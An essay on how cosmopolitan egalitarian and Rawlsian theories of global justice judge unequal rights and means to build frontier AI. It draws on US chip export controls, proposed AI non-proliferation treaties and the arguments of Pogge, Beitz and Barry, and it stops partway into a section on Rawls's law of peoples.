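# Cosmopolitan and Statist Theories of Global Justice on Who May Develop Frontier AI

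## Who may build frontier AI, and what a theory of justice asks about it

Global justice is the part of political philosophy about what people and states owe one another across borders. Most of its literature is about poverty, trade, migration and climate change. A newer subject is the ability to build the most capable AI systems, which only a few companies in a few countries have. Two families of theory disagree about such inequalities. Cosmopolitan egalitarians hold that people owe egalitarian justice to everyone, whatever their country. Statists hold that people owe it only to fellow members of their own state, and that they owe outsiders less, though usually something. The disagreement becomes more pressing when governments turn a difference in capacity into a difference in legal rights, as export controls and some proposed treaties could do.

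Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the term covers different systems each year. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems.

### Who can build at the frontier

Compute is a large part of why so few can build frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Belfield thought another jump of that size possible by 2030. A training run that large would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a unit of measurement. It would draw five gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. No university,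 start-up or open-source group can raise that much. Belfield concluded that rules for frontier AI need to reach only five to ten companies.

These figures rest on Belfield's stated assumption that more compute will keep producing better systems and that no cheaper route will emerge. Better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many small sites, would weaken the link between compute and the capacity to build frontier AI. Compute is therefore a good but imperfect proxy for that capacity.

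The developers at the frontier in late 2026 are American, and only China is close behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a machine-learning conference workshop paper, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap in chips seems wider, at least by the American account. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese producers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was defending American chip policy at the time, so the estimate comes from an interested party.

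Some countries that do not build frontier AI could still stop others from building it. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies each, which Belfield places in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands, for example, has no frontier developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

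### Means, freedom, access and a say

People who discuss "access to AI" tend to conflate four things that a country might have or lack. Brazil is a useful example because American export rules have treated it as neither a close ally nor an adversary.

The *means to build* are chips, electricity, money and skilled people. Brazil has some of each, but not as much as a frontier training run needs. Brazil and its companies have the *freedom to build* if no law or treaty forbids them to train a frontier system. A hospital in São Paulo has *access to finished systems* if it can pay to use a model that a company trained in the United States. A *say in governance* is a vote, a seat or at least a hearing where others decide who may train what, and under which safeguards.

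A country can have any one of these without the rest. Most states today are free to build frontier AI but lack the means. A state could give up its freedom to build in return for generous access, which is roughly what the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) offers on nuclear energy. Access without the other three is fragile, because the supplier can raise the price, change the system or withdraw it, and the customer has no substitute and no vote on those decisions.

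The distinctions also help prevent the common mistake of confusing rights, resources and benefits. A lack of chips in poor countries does not by itself show that anyone is denying them a right. If someone replies that the benefits of AI will reach everyone, that answers a complaint about access but not one about freedom.

### What a right to build could be

"A right to develop AI" has several meanings. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld worked out the standard way to tell such meanings apart. He treated each right as a relation between two parties and defined it by the duties it involves.

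- A has a *liberty* against B to do something when A owes B no duty to refrain from it.
- A has a *claim* against B when B owes A a duty. If the duty is to stay out of the way, it is a *claim against interference*. If the duty is to supply something, it is a *claim to assistance*.

A liberty to do something does not imply a claim on others. Two companies that bid for the same shipment of chips are each at liberty to buy it, and neither has a duty to let the other win. A claim against interference also does not imply a claim to assistance. Someone can have a duty not to sabotage a neighbour's data centre without having a duty to help pay for it.

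If Brazil, for example, has only a liberty to build frontier AI, it does no wrong by building it, but other states may also do no wrong by outbidding it or refusing to sell to it. If Brazil also has a claim against interference, other states wrong it when they block its attempt, such as by threatening its suppliers. If it has a claim to assistance, they wrong it when they leave it without chips. A theory could include the weakest of these three demands on other states without including the other two.

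A *development right* here means a state's or its firms' recognised freedom to build frontier AI. It includes the liberty to build and, in its stronger form, the claim against interference, but not the claim to assistance, which concerns the means to build and needs a separate argument. Every state has the liberty by default, because international law does not presume restrictions on what independent states may do; a restriction has to come from a treaty or from custom. A *two-tier regime* is an arrangement that allows some states to build frontier AI and takes that liberty away from others, the *excluded states*.

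Hohfeld also described *powers*, which are abilities to change what others may or must do, and *immunities*, which protect their holders against such changes. If a country may import chips this year under a list that a foreign official can amend next year, it has permission to import them but no immunity against losing that permission.

### The American export rules

An export control requires a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a far wider scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

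The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies were in the top tier and could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier contained the countries under an American arms embargo, among them China and Russia, to which the United States had already banned sales. The middle tier contained every other country, including Brazil, India and most of the Global South, but also Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) pointed out.

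BIS capped each middle-tier country at about 50,000 H100-equivalent chips for 2025 to 2027. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its cap by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Purchases of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year needed no licence.

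The cap was not very severe for ordinary commercial use. The Carnegie Endowment noted that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, and expected India, but not most other countries, to reach the limit quickly. The cap was severe for building frontier AI, since Belfield's projection for 2030 involves tens of millions of chips. The drafters intended this, because they wanted the largest clusters and the most powerful systems to stay in the United States and a small circle of allies while most trade carried on.

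The cap also did not count every chip in a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that approved companies received separate allowances. Only companies from the top tier could apply for worldwide approval, while companies from elsewhere, except the embargoed countries and Macau, could apply for approval country by country. A large American cloud provider could thus have put a data centre in Brazil without using any of Brazil's allowance, so long as it kept no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any single middle-tier country. This matters a good deal to a Brazilian government that wants to decide what the machines are used for, though perhaps hardly at all to a Brazilian researcher who rents time on them.

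BIS added a control on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained system. For models trained on the very largest clusters, companies could not store the weights in embargoed countries and could export them only to entities headquartered in the top tier, under strict security standards. A firm from the middle tier might have used such a model over the internet but could not have held a copy.

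Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign firms produce with American technology, including chips that no American company makes or sells. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, gives the example of a Taiwanese factory that uses American design software and equipment with American parts. Because of this, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asserts the right to stop the sale of the factory's chips to a third country. A manufacturer that sells anyway risks being put on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American business partners, a loss that would ruin most firms in the industry.

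Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". The three tiers are better read as a plan, the most detailed that any government has published for sorting the world by access to compute, although some commentary, including Kumar's, discusses them as though they still governed trade. The idea may return. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment argued that any replacement should keep some form of country tiers,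 with more countries in the top one and a clearer path into it.

Policy towards China has since moved in both directions. Kumar reports that a BIS rule of 15 January 2026 loosened it by having officials judge licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions included a cap on volume relative to US sales, independent testing of the chips, customer checks, and a 25 percent tariff on foreign-made chips before re-export. Six days later a US House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of Nvidia's next generation of chips to China for two years. In November the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply.

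The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened policy again, in two ways that bear on justice. First, it closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Second, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting others in the administration. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American system.

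The new licence requirement for the five countries exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided that the exporter files reports. An American firm equipping a data centre near São Paulo can therefore import its chips without a licence, while a Brazilian firm next door needs one. A defender of the exemption can argue that American firms are easier to supervise, which may well be true, but the rule still treats firms in the same territory differently according to their owners' nationality.

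Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls it a major development that BIS repealed the tiers and kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

China also has export controls. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including personalised content recommendation based on data analysis, to its catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. A company needs a government licence to export a restricted technology. A third country that turns to Chinese suppliers to avoid American licensing may therefore find that those suppliers need a licence from their own government.

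In Hohfeld's terms, none of these measures removes anyone's liberty to build, since no American or Chinese rule makes it unlawful for Brazil to train a frontier system. The measures restrict access to the means of building one. When the United States stops its own companies from selling, it looks like a refusal of assistance, which wrongs Brazil only if Brazil had a claim to that assistance. When the United States stops a Taiwanese company from selling to a Brazilian one, it blocks a trade between two willing parties, which looks much more like interference. Whether this is also coercion, in the sense that some theories of justice require, depends on how those theories define it.

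### Treaty proposals and the US–China talks

No treaty yet assigns unequal rights to build frontier AI. The proposals that exist differ in how close they would come to doing so.

Belfield's proposal is the most explicit about borrowing from nuclear law. It would create an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield also calls a non-proliferation treaty for AI chips, the parties would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could not avoid the restriction by stockpiling, since each generation of chips is soon out of date. In later phases, the chips might carry controls, such as a component that degrades or disables the chip unless its electronic certificate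 is regularly renewed.

Belfield concedes that critics may attack the Secure Chips Agreement, as they have attacked the NPT, for unfairly dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The comparison is a little unfair to the agreement, because the NPT fixes its two classes by date. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so nothing Brazil does now can change its class. On paper, the Secure Chips Agreement applies the same rule to every state. Any state that meets the standards gets its chips, and one that fails can try again.

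But two other features of Belfield's plan would favor the United States and its allies. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, so the members that already control the supply chain would write the standards. Belfield also proposes that a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the frontier training runs. Brazil might then qualify to import chips but not belong to the project doing the most advanced work.

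Other proposals would limit everybody. Finke examines how to end an agreement under which NATO members and China accept the same limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The limit would slow progress but not stop it, because data and algorithms would keep improving. None of the earlier arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed had specific criteria for dissolving the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

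An equal cap can still protect the signatories' lead, even though it is not a two-tier regime. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to draw level. The notice period should be short enough for the signatories to stay ahead of that state. Finke also expects the signatories to press other states to join, on the ground that the risks threaten all of humanity. A state that joined under pressure would accept a limit that others had negotiated and set, while starting far behind them. Later sections discuss whether the risk of catastrophe could justify this.

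Governments have agreed to much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China decided to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The American side calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By November the two governments also planned to share methods of testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That month, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi also agreed that a human should always take part in military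 decisions that use AI.

This doesn't settle who may build frontier AI, but it does bear on who has a say, since only the two leading powers are negotiating. Kumar points out that under the export controls, a middle-tier country would have had no international forum in which to contest its classification, no right to an explanation and no appeal, and that compute has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kumar wants published criteria, a role for the affected states in setting them, and some form of review, but admits that principled criteria would sort countries too, and that technically strong states would still have the most influence over what counts as principled. Since Kumar's own proposal would sort countries, the complaint must be that they are sorted on the wrong grounds or by the wrong people, rather than that they are sorted at all.

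### The vocabulary of distributive justice

Identifying the right grounds would require a theory of justice, and most of the competing theories share a small set of terms.

*Distributive justice* consists of the principles that determine what shares of benefits and burdens people can claim as their due. A *humanitarian duty* is a duty to relieve severe need. It ends once the need has gone, and it does not require equality. Suppose that frontier systems make it possible to design a cheap drug for a disease that kills children in a poor excluded state. Under a humanitarian duty, the states that have the systems would have to get the drug to the children. Once the children were safe, those states would owe nothing more under that duty, even if they went on to become ten times richer than the rest. Under a principle of distributive justice, that growing gap could itself be a wrong. Much of the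 disagreement between cosmopolitans and statists is over which of the two kinds of duty applies across borders.

The remaining terms come from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) framed the debate for nearly everyone in it, including his opponents. Rawls held that justice applies primarily to the *basic structure*, meaning the main institutions that shape people's life prospects, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. People are born into these institutions without choosing them, and the institutions strongly influence who ends up with what. For example, the rules under which all firms bargain matter much more than a private bargain between two of them.

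Rawls proposed a thought experiment, the *original position*, to find fair principles for the basic structure. Parties must choose the principles that will govern their world without knowing their own place in it, so they cannot rig the rules in their own favour. In Rawls's first version, they are members of one society and do not know their class, talents or aims in life. They must decide how to divide *primary goods*, the things that people want whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

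Rawls argued that the parties would first secure equal basic liberties for all. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. The second requirement is called the *difference principle*. Liberty takes priority over the economic rules, so no gain in income can justify the loss of a basic liberty.

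To see how the difference principle works, suppose a society has two groups of equal size and three possible economic systems. The numbers are each group's expected share of income and wealth.

| System | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Moderate inequality | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Large inequality | 60 | 12 | 72 |

A strict egalitarian would choose equal shares, and someone who cared only about the total would choose large inequality. Under the difference principle, we choose the feasible system in which the worst-off group has the most, which here is moderate inequality. Large inequality fails this test, even though both groups are richer there than under equal shares, because the worse-off group gets 12 when it could have had 14 under moderate inequality.

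Under the difference principle, a two-tier regime for frontier AI might be just if it left the world's poorest people better off than any other feasible arrangement would. It would not be enough for the leading states merely to give the poorest something. This argument rests on two disputed assumptions. The first is that the principle applies to the whole world. Rawls meant it for the members of one society and later wrote a separate theory for relations between peoples, which does not include it. The second is that a right to develop AI belongs with income and wealth, where trade-offs are allowed, and not with the basic liberties, where they are not. Rawls's list of basic liberties leaves out the right to own means of production, and a data centre is clearly a means of production. But a state's freedom to decide its own technological future might resemble political self-government more than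 property ownership.

### The question for every theory

The question for each theory below is whether the inequality in who may build frontier AI is unjust and, if so, to whom and what would make it just.

The answer to the first part depends on whether one means inequality in the means to build frontier AI or in the liberty to build it. In December 2026 the means are very unequal, partly because of American rules, while the liberty is still formally equal. If a theory counts only unequal rights as unjust, it gives no grounds yet for complaint about the liberty to build, though it would if a two-tier treaty came into force. If a theory counts unequal life prospects as unjust, there may already be grounds for complaint. Those grounds would remain even if all export controls ended, because Brazil would still lack the money and the power stations.

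Justice in who may build frontier AI could be owed to at least three groups: individual people in countries without it, those countries as political communities, and their companies. The choice among them affects the verdict on who may build. A Brazilian developer that cannot buy chips may suffer a real loss while Brazilian patients, who get good medical systems from abroad at low prices, suffer none. Citizens can also lose when their government wins the right to build, if it spends money on frontier AI that they needed for clinics.

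The possible ways to make the inequality just correspond to the four things a country might lack, and they compete with one another. Giving Brazil more chips would increase its capacity to build frontier AI, but it would weaken any regime that relies on scarce chips to control dangerous systems. Guaranteed access to finished systems would spread the benefits but deepen dependence on their suppliers. A vote on the rules would give Brazil some control over that dependence, but a majority of states could still vote to stop it from building its own systems.

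## Cosmopolitan egalitarianism: justice is owed to every person alike

Cosmopolitan egalitarians think that decisions about who may build frontier AI can be just or unjust only to individual people. Governments and companies matter because of how they affect people's lives, and they have no claim to a share of their own.

Cosmopolitan egalitarians hold that people's equal worth limits how unequal people in different countries may be. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a life in Brazil matters as much as a life in California, and Wiens (2016), in *Cosmopolitanism and Competition*, points out that many statists start from that premise too. Some statists, such as Michael Blake and David Miller, also accept a global duty to keep people out of absolute deprivation. Statists who accept equal worth deny only that it limits inequality across borders. Cosmopolitan egalitarians therefore need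 a further argument for that limit. The two best-known arguments start from the luck of birth and from the world economy.

### The luck of birthplace

The argument from luck has five steps.

1. People who uphold an institution should be able to justify it to those whom it leaves with worse prospects.
2. Race, sex and parents' social class do not supply that justification, because nobody chooses or earns them.
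3. Nobody chooses or earns a country of birth either.
4. The rules of citizenship, property and trade make people's prospects depend heavily on where they were born.
5. So those who uphold these rules owe a justification to people born in poorer countries, and "you were born there" is not one.

In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1994) illustrates the fourth step by noting that it hardly matters whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, so there is little to justify, but it matters a great deal whether someone is born Mexican or American. Pogge had already made the argument in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), where he calls nationality "one further deep contingency", alongside genetic endowment, race, gender and class (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, 2013).

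The argument is compatible with existing borders. Pogge accepts them for the sake of argument and objects only to states now having full control over the land, resources and capital inside them and an exclusive right to the benefits. For frontier AI, the capital is mostly chips, data centres and the companies that own them.

The general idea behind the argument is *luck egalitarianism*, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck and not from people's own choices. Global luck egalitarians count country of birth as luck. If someone objects that Brazil could have built a chip industry and chose not to, they can reply that even if a Brazilian government made that choice, a Brazilian who is fifteen today had no part in it and will live with the result.

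The argument's weak point is between the third and fifth steps, because an unchosen fact can still make a moral difference. Nobody chooses a disability, for example, yet a disability can give someone a stronger claim to help. A statist can say the same about citizenship, since fellow citizens obey and pay for the same laws whether or not they chose to. The argument therefore puts the burden of justification on those who defend the inequality, but it doesn't show that they can't meet it.

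This requirement also doesn't settle what would satisfy it. Pogge follows Rawls in using the difference principle as the test. Other cosmopolitans use a principle of opportunity instead. *Equality of Opportunity Globalized?* derives global equality of opportunity from equal respect for every person's autonomy, and defends it against the objection that a morality of respect cannot treat citizenship as arbitrary.

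A Rawlsian could call a two-tier regime just if it makes the world's poorest people as well off as they could be. A strict luck egalitarian would say that such a regime is still unfair to people born in excluded states, though perhaps worth accepting for the gains.

### From trade to a global original position

The American political theorist Charles Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, reached a similar conclusion from facts about the economy. Beitz claims only that anyone who finds Rawls's theory plausible within a society should apply it to the world, and does not defend the theory itself.

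Rawls applied the principles of distributive justice to a society, which he understood as a cooperative scheme, and assumed for simplicity that each society was self-contained. Beitz first loosens the idea of cooperation. The slaves of ancient Greece did not cooperate willingly and may not have benefited from the city's existence, but it would be absurd to say that the city owed them no justice. Beitz therefore proposes that requirements of justice apply wherever social activity produces benefits or burdens that would not otherwise exist.

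The world economy does this. Trade and foreign investment raise total output and spread inflation between countries. They also come with institutions such as monetary bodies, tariff agreements, and property rights that give each government control of the resources in its territory. The cooperative scheme therefore extends beyond national borders. If so, the parties in the original position should not know their citizenship, just as they do not know their class. Rawls's case for the difference principle does not depend on the size of the society, so the parties would choose it for the whole world.

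Beitz imagines two self-sufficient countries that begin to exchange apples for pears. He agrees that it would be odd if the richer one suddenly had to share all its wealth, nearly all of which it had produced at home. He therefore suggests a threshold below which trade does not create such a duty. The threshold depends less on the volume of trade than on whether people live under economic institutions that they cannot avoid and that deeply affect their prospects. Beitz admits that this does not fully resolve the problem, and the threshold remains vague. Still, the trade in advanced chips seems to go well beyond the exchange of apples and pears, since a rule made in Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to a Brazilian buyer who never agreed to the rule.

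Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, objected in 1982 that trade may benefit both sides but is not the kind of cooperative scheme that creates duties of fair play. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Barry pointed out that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times without forming a single enterprise with their trading partners. Duties of fair play come from shared public goods, or from arrangements for mutual aid in which everyone can expect to gain. Barry thought that rich countries could not expect to gain from a scheme that insured the whole world against poverty, because they would nearly always be paying.

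Beitz replied in an afterword to the 1999 edition that his original argument was about the institutions that govern trade, not simple exchange. A sale of chips is an exchange, but the rules on who may own, export and resell them are part of a structure that applies to people whether or not they consent. On mutual gain, he replied that the rich within a country may also have little to gain from insuring the poor. Nobody following Rawls thinks this releases the rich from their obligations, because the parties in the original position do not know what wealth they have and so cannot use it to bargain.

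This reply succeeds against the idea that justice requires mutual advantage. It is weaker against someone who grants that the world has common economic institutions but thinks a state differs in kind because it has courts, taxes and police. Beitz treats the lack of such institutions at the global level as a difficulty in carrying out global principles, not as a reason to reject them. Much of the dispute with statists is about whether he is right.

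Beitz also considers an argument that American AI companies might make today, that a wealthy nation deserves a larger share because of its superior technology. If this means that people need high rewards to do the work, the difference principle already allows for incentives. If it means that developers own what they have made, it depends on a theory of entitlement that Rawls rejected. A talented engineer in San Francisco would have produced far less in a country with no chips to work on. Someone who thinks people are entitled to whatever they make or freely trade for will not accept this answer, and will probably not accept Rawls's theory within a country either.

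### Shared institutions or common humanity

The argument from trade makes equality depend on shared institutions. Other cosmopolitans think people have egalitarian claims on one another simply as human beings. The two views differ about an inhabited island that has never had contact with the rest of the world. On the trade argument, outsiders who discover the island would owe its people help in an emergency but not equality, though Beitz would add a claim to natural resources on separate grounds. The other cosmopolitans think the islanders' egalitarian claims are as strong as anyone's.

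The version that rests on institutions has an awkward consequence for export controls. It makes egalitarian duties depend on economic ties, so if the leading states stopped selling a country chips, then finished AI systems, and finally everything else, they would owe it less at each step. The country would have the weakest complaint once it was cut off entirely, even though that is the harshest treatment.

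Beitz avoids this problem in his afterword, where he no longer holds that the extent of existing trade explains why justice applies. He argues that because people's lives affect one another, there will be some international structure, and the right question is which one free and equal persons could accept. Facts about interdependence show only that this question is a practical one. On this view, cutting a country off is a choice about the structure, so the leading states would have to justify it to the people they cut off.

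The version that rests on common humanity avoids the problem, but makes it harder to say who must do what. If Brazil lacks data centres and nobody has obstructed it, it is unclear which other government has failed in its duty. When people share an institution, responsibility for it falls most obviously on those who uphold it.

The choice between the two versions matters little for a two-tier regime, because a treaty that set one up would itself be a shared institution, with rules enforced against people who may never have agreed to them. The versions disagree about the present lack of means to build frontier AI, mainly in countries with few links to the economies that build it.

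### What the difference principle requires of a two-tier regime

A global difference principle allows a two-tier regime only if no feasible alternative would leave the world's worst-off people better off.

Beitz stresses that the worst-off group need not be the population of any particular state. For Pogge's proposed fund, it might be the poorest fifth of humanity. The American AI Diffusion Rule would have put Switzerland and Poland in its middle tier, but very few of the world's poorest people live in either country. Under the difference principle, a Swiss company's loss would matter only through its effects on people much poorer than the Swiss, for example if the company would otherwise have developed a cheap diagnostic system for rural clinics. A cosmopolitan may therefore have less sympathy for some excluded states than their governments would expect.

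Defenders of a two-tier regime must also compare it with options other than a free-for-all, such as an equal cap on everyone, a joint international project, or a two-tier regime that obliges the permitted states to share their gains. Pogge's proposal for a tax on natural resource extraction and pollution shows how the last of these might work. The tax would raise up to 1 percent of world product, or about $270 billion a year in 1994, for the education, health care and livelihoods of the global poor. Two dollars on each barrel of oil would have raised about a sixth of that. Governments could put a similar levy on frontier AI developers. If the leading states could attach such a levy to their regime and chose not to, the regime would be unjust, even if it left the poor better off than they are now.

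Those states might answer that a levy isn't feasible because their voters would never accept it. Beitz and Pogge would both reject this answer. Beitz counts an obstacle against an ideal only if people can't change it over time. Pogge imagines rich countries telling the poor that they care deeply about equality but can't realistically be expected to comply, and thinks these countries should at least try to persuade their own citizens first. A shortage of electricity is a real limit on what a country can build this decade, and so is the danger that spreading the means to build would spread dangerous systems, but the leading states' own reluctance is not.

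Equal freedom to build frontier AI needs as much justification as a treaty that would restrict it, though people often treat that freedom as the natural condition. Pogge argues similarly about property: egalitarian rules are demanding on the rich, who would do better under free markets, but free markets are just as demanding on the poor, who would do better under egalitarian rules, so neither is a neutral starting point. Allowing every state to build frontier AI when only a few can afford to is likewise one possible arrangement among others, and its defenders also have to show that it serves the worst-off.

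Besides the difference principle, Pogge would extend two other egalitarian requirements in Rawls's theory to the world. The first is that people should have roughly equal chances to influence the political decisions that shape their lives. A treaty that the United States and China negotiated between themselves would fail this requirement, however generous its terms. The second is that equally talented and motivated people should have roughly equal chances of a good education and career. A gifted Brazilian engineer has a complaint under this requirement if her nationality keeps her from working on frontier AI. Letting Brazil build frontier AI is one remedy, and a visa to work in California is another. The visa would help her but not the colleagues she leaves behind, and Brazil would still not be building frontier AI.

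### Why a state has no claim of its own

As the example of the engineer suggests, people can have strong claims on frontier AI even if their state has no right to build it. Many discussions miss this and conclude from the injustice of the present inequality that every state should have an equal right to develop frontier AI. That conclusion would follow if states had claims to equality, as persons do within a society. Beitz rejects that analogy. On his account, states are systems of institutions within which people pursue their ends, and they do not have ends of their own in the way that persons do.

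The same reasoning applies to duties. Beitz accepts that states may be the best bodies to carry out global redistribution, since they have the money and the officials, but he derives their obligations from those of the people in them. A state's right to build frontier AI would likewise be derivative. Giving states this right might be a good idea, just as letting parents decide for their children is, but the right extends only as far as its use serves people, both inside and outside the state.

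Suppose that generals rule a poor state that is barred from building frontier AI, and they demand an equal right to build it. They would sell the system's services abroad, keep the income and use the system to find their critics. Someone who believes in the equality of states has some reason to support them, since other governments with bad records are allowed to build. A cosmopolitan egalitarian has to compare how keeping the ban and lifting it would affect people. Lifting it would give the country's poor nothing and make some of them less safe, so the generals have no claim to build.

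The generals' subjects are among the worst-off people in the world, and they do not lose their claim to a share in the benefits of frontier AI because they have bad rulers. Pogge discusses the similar problem of governments that would pocket development money. Such a government may be cut off, and United Nations agencies or charities such as Oxfam can then try to reach the poor directly. If nothing works, the money should go to a country where it will do more good. In the generals' country, a health agency might run diagnostic systems in village clinics while keeping the model on computers abroad. This would give the villagers access to frontier AI without giving the generals chips or the freedom to build it.

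Barry took the opposite view in 1982, arguing that the governments of poor societies should receive funds whatever their domestic policies. The advantage is that rich countries could not use the misconduct of poor governments as an excuse to keep the money, but the generals could then collect it.

The problem may go beyond a few extreme cases. Wiens reviews social science research finding that rulers reliably provide public goods, such as the rule of law and good schools, when institutions constrain their power. Rulers accept such constraints because they need revenue, votes or military help from others. If frontier AI let a government manage with fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers, its people would have less to bargain with. The poor in a repressive state could then be worse off because their state had built frontier AI, even if some of the income reached them.

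The test has to apply to the permitted states as well. If one of their governments let a few shareholders keep all the gains from frontier AI, its claim to build would be no better than the generals'. The leading states should not be the only judges of who is repressive, because they would benefit greatly from disqualifying a competitor. The objection is to what the generals would do, so it would no longer apply if they lost power. A democratic successor might have a good claim to build, and rules that permanently divided states into those that may build and those that may not would wrong the people of that country.

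The result could differ even while the generals were still in power. Suppose their system would provide cheap medical advice to hundreds of millions of poor people in other countries, and nobody else would provide it. A cosmopolitan, for whom those people count too, would have to weigh their gain against the harm to the generals' subjects. Anyone who gives basic liberties the priority that Rawls gives them within a society would probably still refuse, because better health care for some people would not justify persecuting others.

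### National self-determination

Critics object that this view treats political communities only as a means of delivering benefits to people. A country may want to build its own AI for reasons other than income, such as having systems that work well in its languages or keeping its courts and schools from depending on a foreign company. These critics argue that a people is not self-governing in any serious sense if it must prove its usefulness to the world's poor before it may decide such things for itself.

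The American political theorist Michael Walzer has defended the general idea of self-determination, mainly as an argument against foreign intervention. He holds that people are entitled to live as members of a historic community and to express their culture through political forms they have worked out themselves. Beitz takes this seriously in the afterword and explains its force by its effect on individuals. People's political values play a large part in their lives, so outsiders who override a community's decisions frustrate its members' plans. But this holds only if the members broadly agree on those values and their government reflects them. Neither is likely in the generals' country, where the rulers give no one else a say, so self-determination is a poor argument for them to use.

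Pogge adds that respect for different ways of life has limits when people must share one set of rules. One country can be a religious state and another a liberal democracy, but they cannot both have what they want if they disagree about how the world as a whole should be organised. The rules on frontier AI are partly a matter of how the world is organised, because a powerful system built in one country can affect people in all the others. A country's decision to use AI in its courts is much closer to a domestic matter.

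These replies are weaker against a democracy such as Brazil, where elections give the government a much better claim to act for its people. A cosmopolitan can still count self-government as an interest of individual Brazilians, and can object to a regime that takes it away without giving them a say. But if self-government is only one interest among others, a large enough gain for poorer people elsewhere could outweigh it. Brazilians might then have to give up a decision they had made democratically, for the benefit of people who had no part in making it. Cosmopolitan egalitarians accept that this could be just, but many of their critics think it shows what is wrong with the theory.

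## Rawls's law of peoples: equal standing without equal shares

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, holds that no political community would accept, as a basic rule, that benefits to another community can outweigh hardships imposed on itself. He therefore would not ask Brazilians to give up a democratic decision simply because poorer people elsewhere would gain more than Brazilians lost. His theory gives communities equal standing but no claim to equal wealth. Brazil would therefore have a strong complaint if other countries forbade it to try to build frontier AI, but little complaint if they were better at building it.

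### Peoples and the second original position

Rawls calls these communities *peoples*. A people has its own government, and its members share sympathies that make them want to live under it together. It also has a moral character, meaning it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them when the others do the same. Rawls avoids the word "state" because traditional international law let states go to war for their own advantage and treat their populations as they liked, and peoples have neither right. A liberal people must also control its government through elections, and large concentrations of corporate power must not secretly direct that government. This standard is demanding for a country where a handful of companies own the frontier AI.

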